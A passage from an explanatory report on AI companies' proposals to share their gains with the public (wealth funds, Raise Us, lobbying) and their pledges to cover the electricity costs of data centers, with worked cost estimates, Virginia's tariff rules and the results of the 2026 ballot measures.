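Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, had introduced a far more radical bill on June 18. It would give the public a 50% stake in the largest AI companies through a $7 trillion fund, according to his *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Sanders wants the public to have a say in how the companies develop AI. A 5% stake would mostly provide money, since the other shareholders could easily outvote the public.

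### What $1,000 a month would take

The three remedies are easier to compare if each has to provide the same benefit. Paying each of 340 million Americans the trial's $1,000 a month, for example, would cost $4.08 trillion a year, about an eighth of US economic output. The sums here are illustrative, and neither Altman nor OpenAI has proposed them.

As cash, the money would have to come from taxes or borrowing every year.

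If a basic income were paid in compute, each person's share would have to sell for $1,000 a month. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing capacity in 2026, which would come to about $12 a month per American if it gave all of it away. The value would also be unstable. Most people would have to sell their compute to pay rent with it, and the price would fall if hundreds of millions of people tried to sell compute they did not need.

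With ownership, a fund that paid out 4% of its value each year would need

$$\frac{340\ \text{million} \times \$12{,}000}{0.04} = \$102\ \text{trillion},$$

which is about 120 times OpenAI's March valuation. At the same rate, Sanders's $7 trillion would pay each person about $69 a month. OpenAI's 5% would pay about $5 a year.

A fund could start small and grow, and AI companies may become much more valuable. But people who lose their jobs in the next few years would need help long before the fund could replace a salary. Wage insurance or longer unemployment benefits would help them more, and those need tax money soon.

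### The money committed so far

The largest joint effort is Raise Us, a nonprofit that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, a Democrat, and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb, a Republican, launched on June 25, 2026. It aims to raise $1 billion over several years and started with just over $500 million, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026). The main partners are Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Bank of America, IBM, General Motors and several large philanthropies also support it, so the AI labs are providing only part of the initial money.

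Most of the budget will go to pilot programs, beginning in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. Raise Us plans to test wage insurance, incentives for employers to retrain people they would otherwise lay off, and short training courses. Maryland will offer paid service years to recent high school graduates. Raimondo does not expect bold action from Congress in the next few years but hopes it will later copy what works in the states, Boak (2026) reported in *One of the Democratic Party’s brightest stars is co-founding a group*.

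The program is far too small to protect many workers by itself. If wage insurance paid $10,000 to each person who had to take a worse job, the whole $500 million would cover 50,000 people. Even at the low end of Amodei's forecast, about 10 million more people would be out of work. Raise Us could provide better evidence on retraining, which is badly needed. A study of 23 million participants in federal programs found that retraining rarely moved people into jobs less exposed to automation, according to Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026).

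Companies that sell AI have an interest in what Raise Us recommends. Its policy lab takes no corporate money, which should limit their influence, but companies still help fund and design the pilots. Its leaders dislike UBI because they think work gives people more than wages, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big companies aim to ease AI transition for American workers* (2026). The pilots are therefore unlikely to show what to do if there isn't enough work.

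The OpenAI Foundation does take that possibility seriously in a program of its own. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, Siddarth and Zaremba announced an initial $250 million for better economic data, help for displaced workers and research into long-term options, including public wealth funds, windfall taxes and shared access to compute. They wrote that help with changing jobs is "not designed for" a world in which wages make up much less of people's income. The Foundation has also promised $100 million in two rounds to community nonprofits, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. OpenAI itself offered research grants of up to $100,000, and up to $1 million in credits for its models, for work on the ideas in its April paper.

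### Lobbying and political donations

OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, according to its disclosures. In March 2025 it asked the White House to override state AI laws in return for AI companies' voluntary cooperation with the federal government.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has spent much more of his own money. Election filings show that he and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports President Trump. Brockman is also a major backer of Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and has campaigned against supporters of strict state AI laws.

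OpenAI and its leaders also spend money outside politics, and the Foundation's $250 million is larger than any of these political sums. Wanting a public wealth fund is also consistent with opposing state regulation. But Leading the Future chooses candidates by their views on AI regulation, and Brockman's gift to MAGA Inc. supports a president who shows little concern about job losses. This political spending does nothing obvious to get a wealth fund or higher capital taxes through Congress, and may well make the taxes less likely.

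### Objections and replies

The April paper is vague, with no tax rate, fund size or timetable. OpenAI, which had received more than 400 responses by June, says the ideas are "intentionally early and exploratory". That is a fair reply for a first draft, but it is less convincing for the wealth fund, because Altman had already published rates and a way to pay for one in 2021.

Critics also question OpenAI's motives, and some told Fortune that the paper was a cover for "regulatory nihilism". *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) treats it as marketing by a company under pressure from competitors and a coming sale of shares to the public. However, OpenAI conceded in the paper that AI's gains might concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI", which would be unusual in marketing. Giving away $42.6 billion in shares would also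 be a real cost to its other shareholders. But OpenAI made that offer while the White House was restricting the release of one of its models, and a gift to the government could be a good way to win goodwill.

The hardest objection to answer seems to be that public ownership could make the government dependent on the companies it regulates. If voters' dividends rise with AI profits, officials have a reason to be lenient on safety rules or competition cases. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders are among the skeptics, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit*. They would rather have governments build AI themselves. Their *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Schneier on Security, 2026) gives the example of Apertus, a Swiss public model that cannot match the best commercial ones but is much more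 transparent.

OpenAI partly answered this in its April paper, which said the fund could invest in a wide range of assets. That would protect the dividend if the share prices of a few AI companies collapsed, but it would also give the public a smaller share of the gains if those companies became as dominant as Altman expects. Under the July proposal, the fund would instead start out holding only AI companies' shares. In an article on the Sanders plan, Fortune noted a further problem, that owning shares does not by itself make the companies pay for the disruption they cause. Congress would still have to decide who gets the money, and laid-off workers would compete for it with everyone else.

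## Promises to pay for data centers' electricity costs

Many households pay higher electricity bills partly because of data centers. Between January and March 2026, the largest AI companies promised to cover the electricity costs their data centers cause. The value of that promise depends on how a data center affects other people's bills.

### How data centers raise bills

When a utility builds a power line, it usually recovers the cost from all its customers, or ratepayers, over many years. This is reasonable if everyone benefits, but if the utility builds the line mainly for a data center, households help pay for something they did not need. According to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, customers in seven states are paying for $4.4 billion of transmission upgrades that served data centers between 2022 and 2024.

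As a rough example for one household, suppose that utilities collect 12% of that sum each year to cover repayment, interest and profit. If households pay half of it and there are 20 million of them, each pays

$$\frac{\$4.4\ \text{billion} \times 0.12 \times 0.5}{20\ \text{million}} \approx \$13\ \text{a year}.$$

The percentages and the number of households are guesses, and a household in an area with many data centers could pay far more.

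Data centers also raise the market price of power when demand grows faster than supply. The effect is clearest on the grid run by PJM Interconnection, which serves more than 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a later year. The total cost rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in the 2024 auction and to $16.1 billion a year later, Utility Dive (2025) reported.

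PJM's independent market monitor estimated that data centers added $10.48 to the wholesale cost of each megawatt-hour in the first seven months of 2026, according to Utility Dive (2026). A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year, close to the national average, would pay about $105 more a year if its supplier passed on the whole amount. The estimate covers only PJM's capacity auctions, so any effect on the price of the electricity itself would be additional. It also includes demand from data centers that do not exist yet, because PJM buys capacity for the demand it forecasts.

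In these examples the market effect is eight times as large as the grid cost, and it is much harder to trace to one company. Engineers can usually tell which substation a data center needs, but measuring its market effect requires an estimate of what the price would have been without it. The Regulatory Assistance Project, which advises on energy regulation, cites the Chicago area as an example. Rates there rose by 3 cents per kilowatt-hour in June 2025, or about $100–200 a year for most households, mainly because of the auction. But the group also blames slow permitting, long waits to connect new power plants and hurried changes to PJM's rules.

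A third risk is that a data center never opens, or closes early, after a utility has built equipment for it, and other customers may have to pay for that equipment. Up to half of the large data centers in the 2026 pipeline might not be built, according to an estimate cited by Klaus and MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution in *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* (2026). The usual protection is a take-or-pay contract, under which a customer pays for the capacity it reserved even if it doesn't use it.

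### What the companies promised

Microsoft made the first of these promises on January 13, 2026. In *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called it "both unfair and politically unrealistic" to ask the public to pay more for electricity because of AI. Microsoft said it would ask utilities and regulators to set its rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers. It also promised to pay for the transmission lines and substations those data centers require. The commitment applies to data centers that Microsoft builds, owns and operates.

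OpenAI followed a week later with *Stargate Community* (2026), a plan for Stargate, its data center program with Oracle and other partners. In it, OpenAI promises to pay its own way on energy "so that our operations don't increase your electricity prices". In Wisconsin, the developers are to pay for all the power infrastructure through a special rate. In Michigan, the project will use the utility's existing power supply and pay for new battery storage. In Texas, a partner plans to build enough generation and storage to supply most of the site's power. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites* (2026) noted that many details of both companies' plans were unclear.

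On February 11, Anthropic promised to pay for 100% of the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers, and to try to bring enough new power online to match their use. It said that until the new power was available, it would work with utilities and outside experts to estimate how much its demand raised electricity prices, and would cover the increase. None of the other promises includes a payment for such increases.

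However, Anthropic makes these commitments directly only for data centers that it develops with partners for its own use. Where it leases capacity in existing data centers, it is "exploring further ways" to address the effect on electricity prices. The commitments may therefore leave out a large share of its computing, since it rents much of it from cloud companies. Two of these companies, Amazon and Google, have made their own promises, which may cover part of that share.

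On March 4, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, a voluntary agreement with the White House. In it, they agreed to "build, bring, or buy" new power for their data centers and to pay for the necessary grid upgrades. They also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and to pay those rates whether or not they use the power.

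President Trump expanded the pledge on July 23 to include utilities, data center developers and governors. By late November, the White House counted more than 300 participating organizations, which together covered about 80% of the power delivered to American homes and businesses. Anthropic was still not on the list.

| Promise | Grid equipment | Market price | Unused equipment | Who measures the cost | Who can enforce it |
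|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | Partly, by contracting for new supply | No explicit promise | Utilities and state regulators | Regulators, once they approve a rate |
| OpenAI | Yes, on terms that vary by site | Partly, through new supply and lower use at peak times | Depends on the site | No single method; utilities and regulators take part | Regulators and utilities, where there is a rate or contract |
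| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, through new supply or payments | No explicit promise | Utilities and unnamed outside experts | Nobody, unless a contract includes it |
| Ratepayer Protection Pledge | Yes | Partly, through new supply | Yes | Companies, utilities and states, when they negotiate rates | Nobody directly; regulators, once they approve a rate |

Building new power plants only partly solves the problem of higher market prices because it takes years. If a data center opens first, other customers pay the higher price until the new plant is running. Anthropic's promise addresses that period, but its value depends on an estimate that experts could easily dispute.

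### Virginia's binding rules

Virginia, which has the country's largest concentration of data centers, had already gone further than any of these promises. In November 2025 its utility regulator, the State Corporation Commission, ordered Dominion Energy to create a separate class for customers that need at least 25 megawatts and use power fairly steadily. WYDaily (2025) reported that from January 2027, new customers in this class must pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and at least 60% of the generation capacity.

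A company that reserves 100 megawatts and uses none would still pay for 85 megawatts of transmission and distribution and 60 megawatts of generation. The contract lasts 14 years, and a company that leaves early owes the remaining minimum charges as an exit fee, according to the Virginia State Corporation Commission's final order (2025). The company must also provide collateral, on terms that include $1.5 million per megawatt, so the money should be available even if the company fails.

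These rules mainly address the third risk. They leave up to 40% of the reserved generation capacity unprotected, and the contract terms do not apply to data centers that signed up before 2027. The rules also do not settle how Dominion should divide the cost of power plants among its customers. The environmental advocacy group Clean Virginia complained in *State Corporation Commission Approves Dominion Rate Hike, Punts on Data Center Costs* (2025) that the commission had put off that decision until 2027.

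Dominion's largest customers seem to have been paying relatively little. The commission's order cites a study in which Dominion earned a 6.28% return on the equipment serving customers who would fall into the new class, compared with 20.75% for the other customers in their old class. Even in a state with strict contracts, other customers can therefore end up paying some of the cost.

### Is a voluntary pledge worth anything?

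The White House pledge has no penalties, deadlines or measurable targets, and nobody checks whether companies comply. The Next Web's *Trump's data centre power pledge draws scepticism from energy experts* quotes a campaigner who called it a "pinky promise". Consumer groups say some signatories have fought state rules that would make them keep their promises. Trump had described the pledge as "PR help", according to the Associated Press (Boak, 2026, *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*).

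A company that intends to keep the pledge may be unable to do so on its own. Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, argues that the pledge "does nothing to help consumers" because states and their regulators control electricity rates. The utility FirstEnergy has told regulators that current rules, which spread the cost of grid upgrades over all customers, can prevent a company from paying its own share. The July expansion partly answers Peskoe's objection, since utilities and governors influence rates, but the pledge is voluntary and a governor's signature on it does not change rates.

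Klaus and MacCarthy are more positive, arguing that the pledge contains the two most important protections, separate rates for data centers and payment for unused power. State regulators, legislatures and governors could turn these into binding rules. The pledge should also make that politically easier, because the largest companies have publicly accepted the principle and would look bad opposing it. Brookings receives money from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, although Klaus and MacCarthy are not arguing for leaving the matter to the companies.

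Whether the argument is right depends on what the states do. In May, Florida's governor signed a law that he said would stop utilities from passing data centers' energy costs on to households and small businesses. In June, Pennsylvania's governor announced standards that require developers to pay for the new power generation their data centers need, and he wants to make the state's generous tax exemption conditional on meeting them. Georgia's legislature considered a similar protection this year but did not pass it. States also compete for data centers, so each has a reason to avoid being stricter than its neighbors.

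Many states were moving in this direction before March, so it is hard to tell how much the pledge contributed. By February 20, legislators in 30 states had filed more than 300 bills on data centers, and 18 of them would have required a separate rate class for large users.

On September 16 the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026). The bill would require state regulators to consider, but not to adopt, a requirement that customers of 100 megawatts or more pay the full additional cost of serving them. Travis Fisher of the libertarian Cato Institute said of the pledge and the bill that "neither has much force behind it". Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would mostly reinforce changes that states were already making (Howland (2026),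 in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

### Jobs, water and the energy it takes to raise a human

The companies also promised jobs. Microsoft said that a new data center typically creates thousands of jobs during construction and hundreds once it is running, and it agreed to work with building trade unions on apprenticeships. Anthropic gave similar numbers for all its current projects combined. OpenAI planned training academies near its sites, starting in Abilene, Texas. Most of these jobs end when construction does, so a town expecting a large permanent employer may be disappointed. Tax revenue could matter more in the long run, and GeekWire reported that Microsoft said it would turn down local property tax breaks.

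Microsoft promised to return more water to each local water district than it takes out, and to use 40% less per unit of computing by 2030. Its total use could still rise under the second promise if it builds enough data centers. OpenAI emphasized cooling systems that recirculate water. It quoted the mayor of Abilene, who said the site there would use half as much water in a year as the city uses in a day.

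Altman was less diplomatic at a summit in India in February 2026, where he called the claim that ChatGPT uses gallons of water per question "completely untrue, totally insane" because its data centers had largely stopped using evaporative cooling. He may be right about ChatGPT, but 56% of data centers worldwide still use evaporative cooling in some form, according to a report cited in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

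Altman thought concern about electricity was fairer, and said the world needed to move quickly to nuclear, wind or solar power. But he objected to comparing the energy used to train a model with what a person uses to answer one question. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said, citing 20 years of life and the food eaten in that time. He thought the right comparison was the energy each uses to answer a question once trained, and that AI had probably caught up with people on that measure.

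That is a reasonable point about efficiency, but it does not address the complaint about bills. People eat whether or not anyone builds a data center, so the data center's demand is added to theirs. Using less energy per question may not reduce total demand either, because greater efficiency can lead to more use (the Jevons paradox). Residents worried about their electricity bills are also unlikely to be reassured by a chief executive comparing the energy used to run a chatbot with the energy used to raise a child.

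### Did the promises win consent?

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them and won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

Voters approved 27 local measures against data centers, according to Ballotpedia (Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*). Twenty of these were full bans, partial bans or six-month pauses, and only one, in Perry, Ohio, was about financial guarantees from developers. Voters also defeated 13 measures that would have supported data centers or allowed them at particular sites. This suggests voters mostly wanted to keep data centers out rather than get better terms,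 although towns generally cannot set electricity rates anyway.

The results do not represent the whole country. Of the 41 measures, 21 were in Ohio and nine were only advisory, and places where data centers are uncontroversial had little reason to hold a vote. But the industry did about as badly as it could have, and the issue also mattered in larger races. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers" (Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

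OpenAI had presented its Wisconsin deal, in which the developers pay for all the power infrastructure, as an example of paying its own way. Voters in Port Washington, the planned site of a $15 billion Stargate campus, still approved restrictions in the spring, according to Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026).

Opposition rose by 12 points in Annenberg's surveys between about the time of the March pledge and the summer. In July, New York's governor ordered a one-year pause on large data centers, which goes well beyond asking companies to pay for their data centers' power. Still, opposition might have grown even faster without the promises.

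People's bills have given them little reason to reconsider. In PJM's region, the total wholesale cost of power was 46% higher per megawatt-hour in the first seven months of 2026 than a year earlier. The pledge could not have prevented that, because PJM had held the relevant auctions before March. The July auction, for the year starting in June 2028, is a slightly better test of the pledge. The price again hit the maximum that federal regulators allow, and PJM still fell 6,831 megawatts short of what it needs for a reliable supply (PJM, 2026). Any new power plants the companies are planning have not yet eased the shortage.

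The White House says that some customers are already benefiting. Its best example for households is Georgia, where it credits the utility Southern Company with a rate freeze and savings of over $100 a year for a typical customer (White House's *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers*). A large customer can lower other people's bills if it pays more than it costs to serve, because the extra money helps cover the grid's fixed costs. But several of its other figures are projections over many years, and the White House does not show that the pledge caused any of these deals.

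Even much better results on bills might not change many minds. Only 15% of the opponents in Gallup's survey gave higher utility bills or energy costs as a reason, and Klaus and MacCarthy doubt that solving the problem of bills would turn opposition into support. People who care about bills may not believe the promise. In a Consumer Reports survey, 75% of adults were not confident that large developers would cover all their costs.

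A household would also struggle to tell whether the companies had kept their word. Its bill could still rise because of fuel prices or the replacement of old power lines, and the bill would not show the increase that the household had avoided.
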